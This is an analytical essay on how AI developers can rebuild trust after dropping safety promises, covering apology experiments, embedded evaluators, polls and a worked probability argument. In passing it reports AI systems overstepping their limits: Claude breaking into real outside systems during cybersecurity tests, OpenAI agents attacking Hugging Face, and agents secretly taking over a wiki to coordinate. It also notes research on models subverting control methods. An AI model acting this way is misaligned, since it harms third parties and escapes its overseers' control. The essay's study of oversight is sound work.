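| Energy company (2017) | Investigation under way | 2.44 | 3.59 | 1.15 |
| Energy company (2017) | Hidden-camera footage | 2.43 | 3.16 | 0.73 |
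| Job applicant (2004) | Official ruling | 2.63 | 2.72 | 0.09 |

Those who apologised scored between 2.2 and 2.7 whatever the evidence. Those who denied the accusation scored about 4.4 when the evidence was hearsay but only 2.7 after an official ruling. The chief executive does not fit this pattern. Denial helped him little even though the evidence against him was anonymous, possibly because participants had watched him make the promise. The experiments also differed in country, offence and wording, so the table is only suggestive.

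### Promises after lies

Participants in these experiments had lost nothing from the offence they judged. Schweitzer and colleagues instead had 262 people play seven rounds of their money game, in which the partner kept whatever players passed to him in the first two rounds and returned $9 in each later round.

For half the players, the partner also lied. Before the first round he wrote that he would return $12, and before the second he wrote "I'll really return $12 this time". Before the third round, he promised to return $9 in every round, apologized ("I really screwed up"), did both, or sent no message. He could send no messages after that.

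The next table shows how each message changed the share of players who passed the money, in percentage points. The figures are estimates from a statistical model of the players' choices. The first three rows compare players who received the message with players who had the same history but received none. The last row compares players whose partner had lied with players whose partner had only been selfish, when neither group received a message before round 3.

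| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Promise after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Lies, no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |

When the partner had been selfish but had not lied, a promise immediately restored most of the lost trust. Its advantage then faded, because players who had received no promise also saw the partner return $9 each time and came to trust him. When the partner had lied, a promise had only about an eighth of that initial effect. The apology made no significant difference in any of these rounds.

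The harm done by lying grew with time. In round 3, players were equally wary of a selfish partner and a lying one. After more rounds of fair play by their partners, most players forgave the selfish partner, but many stayed wary of the liar. The earnings that Schweitzer and colleagues report imply that 89% of players would eventually pass the money to a partner who had only been selfish, compared with 52% for one who had also lied. If the liar sent both a promise and an apology, the figure rose to 73%.

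The conclusion that trust never fully recovers after lies is somewhat uncertain, because the long-run figures extend a trend from only four rounds. The estimated long-run loss of 37 points could plausibly be as small as 4 or as large as 70. A survey at the end of the game, after every player had seen five fair rounds in a row, offers more direct evidence. Among players who had received both a promise and an apology, those whose partner had lied rated their trust in him at 2.64 out of 7, compared with 4.85 for those whose partner had not.

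The apology did little here, although an apology helped the accountant accused of ignorance. One reason is that keeping all the money is deliberate, and apologies tend to work badly after deliberate acts. Another reason, which Schweitzer and colleagues point to, is that the accountant also said it would not happen again, whereas the apology in the game contained no promise, explanation or offer to repay the money. Some of the benefit that other studies attribute to apologies may come from the promises inside them.

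### Apologies with and without money

The partner's apology cost him nothing, and a company can send a million apologies for almost nothing. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) tested whether spending money makes an apology more effective. The field experiment covered 1.5 million customers of Uber, where three of the four authors worked at the time. Customers entered the experiment in 2017 when a trip arrived much later than the app had predicted, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes.

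The researchers assigned these riders to eight groups, combining four messages with either a $5 coupon or no coupon. Some riders received no apology, some a basic apology, some an email admitting that the estimate was wrong, and some an email with a commitment: "We're working hard to give you arrival times that you can count on." The researchers then tracked the riders' spending, minus any discounts, over the next 84 days.

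Riders who received neither a coupon nor an apology spent an average of $45.42 in the first week. A coupon raised spending by about 1.5%, with or without the basic apology. The basic apology alone raised it by 0.7%, which could be due to chance. By the end of the 84 days, riders who had received only an apology had taken about 1% fewer trips than riders who had received nothing.

The coupon seems to have worked as compensation and not only as a discount, because it had more effect after a late trip than at a random time. But it recovered only part of the lost spending. In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated that very late trips reduce a rider's later spending by 5% to 10%. If that estimate applies to the same period as the coupon's 1.5% gain, the coupon recovered 15% to 30% of the loss.

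Promising to do better may have made things worse. After 84 days, riders who had received a coupon with either of the other two apologies were spending about 1% more than riders who had received nothing. Riders whose coupon came with the promise were spending an estimated 0.6% less than those who had received nothing, though that difference could be due to chance.

The evidence against repeated apologies was clearer. When riders had a second late trip, the researchers sent another apology to a random half of them, and did the same after a third. The first apology with a coupon had raised spending by 2% in the short term. The second made no significant difference, and the third reduced spending compared with riders who had received only two. The researchers argue that an apology implies a promise to improve, which the next late trip breaks.

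A late ride is a competence failure, since most riders will blame traffic or a poor forecast rather than dishonesty. The accountant experiments suggest that apologies should work best after this kind of failure, but apologies without a coupon had almost no effect. Even with a coupon, apologies worked least well after moderately late trips. Halperin and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that riders can blame an extreme delay on traffic but are more likely to blame a moderate one on the company. However, the experiment measured spending, not trust, and people may appreciate an apology without taking more rides.

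### What changes for an AI developer

The experiments on Renergi and Whitfield suggest that the basic pattern holds for companies and their leaders as well as job applicants. But a developer that changes a published policy differs from all the offenders in these studies in what it can deny, what it can apologise for and who its audience is.

Unlike an accountant accused of filing a false return, a developer cannot deny changing a document that anyone can read. It can only deny what the change means, for example by saying that its mission has not changed. Jared Kaplan did this when he claimed that Anthropic had not made a U-turn. Such a denial probably works better on people who know less about the change. People who have seen only a headline are in a similar position to the students who heard hearsay, and a confident denial may reassure them. Researchers and journalists who have compared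 the two versions are closer to the students who read the board's ruling, and denial did not help the applicant with those students. Any benefit with the wider public may not last, because journalists write the headlines that the public reads next.

Some developers have changed a commitment without mentioning it, as Google did when it deleted its list and OpenAI did when it reworded its mission. This differs from the silence that Ferrin and colleagues studied, which followed an accusation. It does the developer no harm if nobody notices the change, but if somebody does, the public hears the critic's account first. Gilbert's research suggests that many people will believe that account before they hear the company's.

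A developer that apologises has to choose what to apologise for. By admitting only that OpenAI had rushed its Pentagon agreement, Altman in effect asked people to see a competence violation, the kind for which apologies work best. Whitfield's case suggests that a leader gains a great deal if people accept this interpretation. But the newspaper article told participants whether Whitfield's competence or his integrity was at fault, and said that his critics and defenders agreed. A developer's critics will dispute its account and blame its integrity instead.

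A developer can also apologise for having promised too much. Holden Karnofsky came close to this when he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it could not undo its commitments. Such an apology is consistent with the new policy, but it also implies that people were wrong to rely on the company's earlier assurances. No experiment described here tested this kind of apology.

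The most important difference from the experiments may be that a developer usually keeps the disputed policy after apologising. In the experiments, the offence was over by the time the offender apologised. The accountant had filed one false return, and the partner in the money game began to return $9. A developer that apologises but keeps its policy is more like a partner who apologises and continues to return nothing. Nobody tested that version of the game, but trust would be unlikely to recover, because most of the lasting improvement came from the partner's fair conduct.

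There may be an exception for people who, like Oliver Habryka, support the new policy and object only to the broken promise. For them, the offence is in the past, so an apology could help if they believed it. *Denials and apologies* argues that a denial or an apology works only when people find it credible, and notes that few studies have tested sincerity.

Compensation is also harder for AI developers to arrange than it was for Uber. Uber's late passengers lost a few minutes, but it is hard to say what each member of the public lost when a developer dropped a safety promise, or what would make up for it. Donors and employees who relied on the promise have more definite claims. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the restructured company could count as compensation to the charity for giving up profits above the old cap, but it does not compensate people who wanted OpenAI to stay free of shareholders'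 interests.

The public also differs from the participants in these experiments in that people discuss the news with each other. In *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups*, Kim, Cooper and colleagues (2012) showed the accountant films to students, who judged her both alone and, after a five-minute discussion, in groups of three to six. Their results cover 142 groups with 570 members. Groups were generally harder to win back than individuals, but the gap disappeared when the accountant gave the more effective answer, either an apology for ignorance or a denial of cheating.

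Groups were harsher because members heard new arguments against the applicant, not because they felt pressure to conform. People who first judged her alone changed their assessments after the discussion, and those who began in a group kept its view when they later judged her alone. If the same happens on a larger scale, a developer that chooses the wrong response will lose more trust when the public discusses it than experiments on individuals suggest, and later statements may not undo the damage. But a five-minute discussion among classmates who have all seen the same film is a poor model of social media, where people choose whom to listen to and often haven't read the policy in question.

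The effect of a new promise may depend on whether people think the old one was sincere. The partner in the money game broke his word within minutes, so players could reasonably conclude that he had never meant it. Anthropic's promise to pause remained in its written policy for more than two years. People who think the company meant it at the time may react more like players whose partner was selfish but had not lied, and a new promise could quickly win back some of their trust. People who think it was marketing from the start have little reason to believe a new one.

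Even when people believe a promise, they need evidence that it is being kept. After every round of the game, players learned what their partner had returned, or would have returned if they had passed the money. Without that information, players who had refused to pass the money would never have seen their partner improve. Outsiders seldom get such regular evidence about a developer's safety promises, some of which apply only in rare circumstances. Anthropic's current promises to delay its work, for example, cover two situations that may never arise. A developer could keep such a promise for years without giving the public any new reason to trust it, but a single visible breach would give people another reason to distrust it.

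## Structural reforms that limit the developer's freedom

A developer that wants people to believe a new promise can make the promise harder to break. It can give another body power over its decisions, or let outsiders check whether it keeps the promise. Both are structural reforms, meaning changes in rules, ownership or outside oversight that limit what the developer can do later.

A structural reform limits a developer's freedom if it prevents the company from doing something it could previously do, or from doing it unseen. Compensation repays people for the past but leaves the company as free as before. A new promise changes little if the people who made it can also withdraw it. Good results don't limit a company either. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, was cautious but didn't commit the company to anything.

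Some arrangements are only partly structural reforms. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the directors is a structural constraint, but its stake in the business is at most compensation.

### Restraint or regret

In experiments, how well a constraint works seems to depend on what people think of the offender. One might expect otherwise, since a shopkeeper who locks the till needn't care whether the cashier who stole from it is sorry.

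*Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression* (Dirks, Kim and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments on two responses that go beyond words: penance, in which the offender accepts a loss, and regulation, in which rules or monitoring make a repeat less likely. *Regaining trust after a transgression* (2011), a summary from the University of Southern California, describes the designs. In two experiments, participants played a game with a virtual partner who at a set point kept all the money the pair had earned. The other two used a fictional chief executive who, like Jack Whitfield, broke a promise to share in his employees' pay cut.

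Penance and regulation could both repair trust, but only to the extent that people saw them as signs of repentance, meaning regret and a resolve to change. Apologies also worked by leading people to believe the offender was repentant. According to the university's summary, preventive measures and offers of money were sometimes less effective than a convincing apology, but they were effective alongside one.

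It also matters whether the offender chose the measure. Peter Kim, one of the researchers, argued that Anthony Weiner, a US congressman who resigned after a sexting scandal, would regain no trust by resigning because he had so clearly been forced into it. The resignation would have helped, Kim argued, if people had seen it as a punishment Weiner chose for himself.

Dirks and colleagues found that people learned less from signs of repentance after an integrity violation than after a competence violation. Some made-up numbers show why this could happen. Suppose half of all companies in trouble have really changed. After a technical failure, 90 in 100 changed companies and 30 in 100 unchanged ones invite outside inspectors. An invitation then raises the probability that a company has changed from 50% to 75%. After a dishonest act, unchanged companies have more reason to look reformed, so suppose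 70 in 100 of them invite inspectors, while the figure for changed companies stays at 90. An invitation then raises the probability to only 56%. If a law forces every company to admit inspectors, their arrival doesn't show which companies have changed.

A reform is stronger evidence that a company has changed if an insincere company would hate to adopt it. If changed and unchanged companies are equally common, and 60 in 100 changed companies would permanently sign away some control but only 10 in 100 unchanged ones would, then a company that signs has an 86% chance of having changed.

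A reform can prevent harm even if it reveals nothing about a company's motives. An inspector may allow people to rely on a developer without trusting it more, which might satisfy someone who mainly worries about dangerous models.

*A cognitive process model of trust repair* (Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais, 2020) explains the effect of reform differently. It proposes that voluntary efforts at repair persuade the victim that the cause of the breach is unlikely to recur. The offender then seems fairer, and the victim becomes more willing to trust. Two experiments supported this sequence for extensive apologies, and the researchers also found support for it with compensation and structural change.

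This is awkward for developers that blame a reversal on competition, because neither an inspector nor a new board member would end competition. If Tomlinson and colleagues are right, a convincing reform would have to address the competitive pressure, perhaps by binding rivals to the same rule.

It is also unclear how a company shows regret. *Heads will roll!* (Ferrin, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) measured trust in a chief executive and in the company after the executive had done something wrong. In the scenario, the board either dismissed the executive or required an apology and an act of penance. Both responses could influence trust in the executive and in the company. Perceived repentance and the belief that the executive was separate from the remaining leaders helped explain the effect on trust in the executive, but not the effect on trust in the company. A developer may therefore not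 need to look sorry for its reforms to work, though this is only one experiment, and only one person was at fault in it. When a developer drops a promise, the whole leadership has usually approved the decision, so there may be no obvious person to dismiss.

### Repairing trust in a whole organisation

Gillespie and Dietz developed their theory specifically for organisations. They distinguish measures that constrain bad conduct, such as monitoring, sanctions and removing bad incentives, from measures that demonstrate good conduct, such as apologies, reparations and meeting new commitments. They argue that an organisation needs both, because people who have stopped expecting harm don't automatically expect anything good.

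Constraints probably matter more after a failure of integrity than after a failure of ability, because people discount displays of honesty that a dishonest organisation could also put on. A constraint depends less on the organisation's character.

This seems to conflict with the finding that signs of repentance are less informative after integrity violations. Both can be true if a constraint is both a sign of regret and a barrier to further misconduct. The sign is less convincing when it comes from a dishonest company, but the barrier is more useful, because an incompetent company needs training more than restraints. If so, a developer accused of bad faith gains most from a constraint that people expect to hold. A constraint it can cancel at will is mainly a sign of regret, which people discount when it comes from such a company.

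Gillespie and Dietz divide repair into four stages.

1. **Immediate response.** Leaders acknowledge the failure, express regret and announce a full investigation. They also stop anything they already know to be causing harm.
2. **Diagnosis.** The organisation finds out what went wrong, looking beyond the obvious culprits, and makes the findings open. A rushed diagnosis damages trust, and so does a slow one.
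3. **Reform.** It changes whatever the diagnosis found at fault, apologises where it was responsible and offers reparations to those it harmed.
4. **Evaluation.** It checks whether the reforms are working and corrects them.

The stages suit accidents and scandals better than dropped promises. Investigators have to find out why a ferry sank, but a developer that drops a promise already knows it did so on purpose. Its diagnosis would have to explain why it made a promise it was unwilling to keep. Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure that Anthropic's old policy created is a partial example. But he led the policy's rewrite, and Gillespie and Dietz recommend hearing from a representative cross-section of the organisation.

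They also argue that reforms in different parts of an organisation must be consistent with each other. Ethics training achieves little if managers still reward people for hitting targets regardless of how they do it. After a breach, people watch closely for signs of another, so even a minor inconsistency can set back the repair of trust.

Gillespie and Dietz did not test these proposals, which concern employees' trust. They do cite a 2005 study by Nakayachi and Watabe, who found that consumers regained some confidence in an organisation when it voluntarily introduced monitoring and sanctions. Mayer and Davis found that trust rose after a real firm improved its performance appraisals, but that firm was not recovering from a broken promise. Its employees also experienced the new system themselves, while most people will only read about a reform at an AI developer.

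### Four questions to ask of a reform

The research suggests four questions for judging whether a reform really limits a developer.

1. **Who can undo it?** If the developer can cancel the reform alone, the reform is close to a new promise.
2. **Who checks it?** The checker needs enough access and skill to find a problem, and enough independence to report it.
3. **What happens on a breach?** The possibilities run from bad publicity to the removal of directors or a court order.
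4. **Can the public see the result?** A private report may improve the company's conduct, but it gives outsiders no new reason for trust.

The OpenAI Foundation's control over the company would be fairly hard for the company to undo. The attorneys general who held talks with OpenAI before its retreat in 2025 could object again if it tried to end the nonprofit's control. The Foundation can also respond to a breach by using its power to appoint directors. A committee of its board can use outside assessors to check on the company, but the public will see only part of what they tell the committee.

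Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had less control over the company's safety policy, because the board only had to consult it about updates. Consultation gives the trustees a chance to object to a change, but not the power to block it. The Trust also has less direct influence through the directors it elects to Anthropic's board, who are only some of its members. Anthropic still removed the promise to pause from the policy.

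### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that it followed news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pledges are therefore mainly a response to fears about controlling AI, not to developers dropping their founding promises. Outside evaluators can reveal that a company is breaking its safety policy, but they can't stop it from rewriting the policy.

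Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. METR's staff can see that material and publish their own conclusions. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues.

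OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their tasks are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on their requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

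The agreements differ most clearly in what the public can learn. As recently as June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its evaluation of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model (METR, 2026). The later agreements give evaluators more freedom.

| Agreement | Control over the report | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can say about omissions |
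|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve it | Anything it declined to approve | METR disclosed the approval rule |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whether METR thinks each redaction is justified |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Transluce | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

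The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because a developer can use a powerful model inside the company without ever releasing it, and outsiders have no other way to examine it. But Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes there too. This makes the Foundation and the assessors more useful together than either is alone, since the assessors have the information and the Foundation has power over the board.

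Anthropic's redaction rules can still hide a lot, even though they look narrower. On 5 November, METR published a report about how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Because METR was free to disclose this, readers know to trust the conclusion a little less, which is better than not knowing that evidence is missing.

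Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, but the same control would let a company remove findings that are embarrassing but reveal no trade secrets.

### How independent the evaluators are

A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR's work for the November report involved the equivalent of only two and a half full-time people, who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews.

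Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority. A bank cannot send its examiners home because it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally, a word it also used in 2023 for the safety policy it later rewrote. Anthropic and OpenAI have also joined a White House accord on working with outside evaluators. Either company would break its word to the government by abandoning evaluation altogether, but the accord, like Anthropic's commitment, is only a pledge.

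An evaluator's independence also depends on its funding and social ties. Anthropic did not pay METR for the November report, but gave it free use of Anthropic's models. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection is fair, but METR was willing to publish the size of Anthropic's redactions, which is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it.

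Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a client's money has a reason to avoid upsetting the client, even if nobody asks it to.

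OpenAI's assessors face more basic limits. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches the team and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. This would probably make employees with complaints about the company hesitate to come forward. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

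Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners, but thought it appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. In about nine weeks, a reform that might have won trust came to be seen as another reversal. OpenAI would have done better to promise only a limited pilot in September and then deliver it. It can still regain some trust, because Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

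### Whether the public notices

A reform can restore trust only among people who hear of it. Most Americans still had no opinion of Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon, even though that was far more dramatic than the wording of a redaction clause. Very few Americans probably know what METR is, let alone what it is allowed to publish.

People are more likely to hear about an evaluator's findings. NPR reports that METR's November report raised concern about AI speeding up its own development, and that some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. A good evaluator will sometimes produce bad news like this. Gillespie and Dietz expect an organisation that frankly discloses its faults to lose trust in the short term, though they think concealment does more damage.

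Polls could make a good reform look like a failure. If trust in a developer fell by five points after a harsh report, the drop would show that people disliked the findings, but not what they thought of the company for letting evaluators publish them. A researcher could measure that by giving all participants the same findings and telling only half that the company had given up its right to block the report.

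### Amodei's argument from results

In August 2026 Amodei argued for another way to win back the public. In a statement quoted on the blog of the programmer Willison (2026), he wrote that people disliked AI because of a crisis of trust decades in the making. Ordinary people, he wrote, suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of always looking for new ways to cheat them. He thought marketing would not change that, because most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He accepted that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

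Much of this is plausible. A working cure would clearly be more than advertising, and nearly everyone would hear about it. A rare success is also strong evidence of skill. Some people distrust AI companies because they have heard so much about benefits and seen so few, and a cure would directly address that complaint.

But the suspicion Amodei describes is about motives, and a cure is mainly evidence of ability. A company that wanted to exploit people would also have reason to sell them a cure for cancer. Gillespie and Dietz doubt that good evidence about one ground of trust carries over to the others. In experiments by Hornsey and colleagues, a reputation for competence did not reduce the trust an organisation lost after wrongdoing. Someone who believes Anthropic misled the public about pausing could admire its scientists and still doubt its next promise. Greater ability might make that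 person more worried, since a company that can cure cancer can probably also build more dangerous models.

Amodei was discussing distrust of AI in general, not broken commitments, and his pledge on evaluators a month later shows that he wasn't relying on cures alone. Results can also be evidence of integrity when the company gives up something to achieve them. If a developer promised to sell a drug cheaply and kept the price low when patients would have paid ten times as much, people would learn about its principles as well as its technical ability.

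Even then, the evidence would be about drug prices. Players in Schweitzer and colleagues' money game regained trust by watching their partner act fairly in the same matter in which he had cheated them. For a developer that dropped a promise to pause, the equivalent would be a pause that lost it customers or its lead over a rival. The developer would have to announce the conditions for the pause beforehand and leave evaluators free to report whether it had really stopped.

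## Whether safety claims still deserve belief after a reversal

Outsiders seldom see a developer keep a promise against its own interests. Usually they have only a safety claim, a developer's public statement that a model, or its way of developing models, carries acceptably low risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, six months after the company dropped its promise to pause. It rated as low the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models, meaning models with goals their developers did not intend. People who felt misled in February had to decide whether to believe that rating.

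### Truth, credibility and the right to decide

The models and the safeguards around them determine whether a claim of low risk is true, but the developer's credibility depends on what it would have said if the risk had been high. A credible developer may still not have the right to decide how much risk other people should bear. Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that the developer has this right.

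A safety claim from a dishonest company can still be true, for instance because its model is too weak to do much harm, and honest companies make mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company came across them in August while assembling material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's first count was too low, but that is no sign that it was lying.

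A company can also be right and honest about a risk without being entitled to decide whether other people should bear it. People who live beside a chemical plant may believe the owner's estimate of the chance of an explosion and still object that nobody asked them whether they accepted that risk.

Dropping a promise doesn't change what an existing model can do, so a reversal mainly affects the developer's credibility. It can also reduce the developer's legitimacy if people had accepted its self-regulation because of the promise.

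### What Americans think of the companies' candour and authority

Pollsters have asked Americans about the credibility of AI companies in general and their right to decide, but not about a company that had changed a promise. The answers show how credible people think the companies are, which may differ from how much they deserve to be believed.

Laughlin reports that in Morning Consult's May 2026 survey of 1,048 adults, only 13% agreed that American AI companies are upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products, and 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. However, agreement was low for all the survey's statements about these companies. Only 31% agreed with the most popular favourable statement, that the companies help to make information easier to access.

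Many Americans who hear a safety claim have probably not made up their minds about the speaker. 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% called the leaders neither credible nor untrustworthy. Similarly, 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk, so at least 54% called them neither upfront nor dismissive.

Anthropic (2026) studied the right to decide through an online survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which YouGov conducted in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%. Anthropic's sponsorship is unlikely to explain this result, since the company would have wanted a better one. But the interviews ended two months before Anthropic dropped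 its promise to pause, so the survey cannot show how that reversal affected the company's legitimacy. The question also used the word "trust", so some respondents may have been thinking about honesty rather than the right to decide.

The two surveys give some reason to think that people separate good conduct from the right to decide. People may think companies handle AI better than the government does and still prefer someone else to be in charge. In Morning Consult's survey, the share who trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly was 14 points smaller than the share who did not, while the gap for the federal government was 28 points. In Anthropic's question about decisions, however, the companies did worse than the government. The surveys were months apart and measured trust differently, so this comparison is only a hint.

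A later survey by Just Capital, an organisation that studies what the American public wants from companies, found something similar. It asked 1,000 adults in August 2026 who should oversee AI, and 18% chose an industry coalition, rising to 29% among people who use AI daily. A developer could publish perfectly accurate risk reports and still face this objection, which is to its authority rather than its accuracy.

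### From a broken promise to a doubtful claim

The argument that people should believe a developer's safety claims less after a reversal has three premises. A reliable developer here means one careful enough to find dangers in its models and honest enough to report them.

1. Outsiders cannot check most of a safety claim, so how far they should believe it depends partly on whether the developer is reliable.
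2. An unreliable developer is more likely than a reliable one to reverse a founding commitment.
3. An unreliable developer is also more likely to claim that risk is low when it is not.

The premise that outsiders cannot check much has good support. One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's case on misalignment is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that it has failed to notice. This claim rests partly on the company's experience with earlier models and with training processes it designed to be adversarial, and few outsiders have comparable experience. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

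The link between reversals and unreliability is easier to doubt, because strong competition might push even a careful, honest company to drop a costly promise.

### The argument in numbers

All the probabilities in this example are made up. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.7 chance that a developer is reliable. A reliable developer would reverse its promise with probability 0.2, and an unreliable one with probability 0.6. Once the developer does reverse it, the chance that it is reliable falls to

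(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.44

The developer then claims that its new model carries low risk. Before the claim, the observer put the probability of low risk at 0.6 for either type of developer. Both types always claim low risk when the risk is low. When it is not, a reliable developer still makes the claim with probability 0.2, perhaps because its tests missed something, and an unreliable one makes it with probability 0.9.

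Without the reversal, the chance that this developer would make the claim about a risky model is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. After hearing the claim, the observer's belief that risk is low would be

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.41) ≈ 0.79

After the reversal, the chance of a false claim about a risky model rises to 0.44 × 0.2 + 0.56 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59, and the belief becomes

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.59) ≈ 0.72

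The developer's reputation falls by 26 points, but belief in its claim falls by only 7. The claim still raises the observer's belief above the original 0.6, because even an unreliable developer is slightly more likely to report low risk when risk is low. If the observer were certain that the developer was unreliable, the belief would still be 0.63. A reversal can therefore make a safety claim very weak evidence, but in this example it never makes the claim evidence that the model is dangerous.

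The result depends on how well the reversal distinguishes reliable developers from unreliable ones. If competition would lead a reliable developer to drop the promise half the time, the chance that the developer is reliable falls only to 0.66, and belief in its claim falls only to 0.77. The loss is larger if unreliable developers also build riskier models. Suppose the initial chance of low risk is 0.66 for a reliable developer and 0.46 for an unreliable one, so that the average before the reversal is still 0.6. The reversal then lowers belief in the claim from 0.76 to 0.64.

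Observers also have evidence about a developer besides the reversal. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Dario Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, who had listed the rewritten safety policy among reasons to doubt Anthropic. Amodei listed steps that he said had hurt the company commercially, including its support for SB 53 (a Californian law on advanced AI), its strict safeguards against biological weapons, and its dispute with the Pentagon.

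In the example, a costly step that a reliable developer is twice as likely to take as an unreliable one would raise the chance of reliability from 0.44 to 0.61. A step that a reliable developer is three times as likely to take would cancel the effect of the reversal. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's steps were costly, but thinks Anthropic had to take several of them for other legitimate reasons, which would make those steps weaker evidence of reliability.

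### A promise is about conduct, a claim is about facts

Defenders of a developer can object that a broken promise has little to do with whether a risk report is accurate. Circumstances may make a promise unwise to keep without forcing anyone to misreport a test result, and a developer that is unreliable about its commitments may still be scrupulous in its reporting.

Competition puts pressure on safety claims as well as promises, so this is not a good answer. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. Admitting that a model is dangerous can put a company behind, just as a pause can.

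Yet a developer's defenders can use the same reasoning to make a better reply. Holden Karnofsky found that the old promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to conclude that a model had crossed a higher threshold, so dropping the promise may have made honest reporting easier. In the example, if this made either type of developer about a third less likely to make false claims, belief in the claim would return to 0.79 despite the damage to the developer's reputation.

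Anthropic's later risk ratings are consistent with this but don't prove it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". But more capable models could justify a higher rating whatever the company had promised. Anthropic also still has customers and regulators to reassure.

A developer's record on earlier safety claims is more direct evidence of whether to believe its next one than a dropped promise is. Calvin's list also includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test rather than evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled the matter better. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI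 seems to have known for many months, without disclosing it, that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on tasks. Even people who don't care about founding promises have reason to consider both cases when either company next describes its models as safe.

### How much credit an open admission deserves

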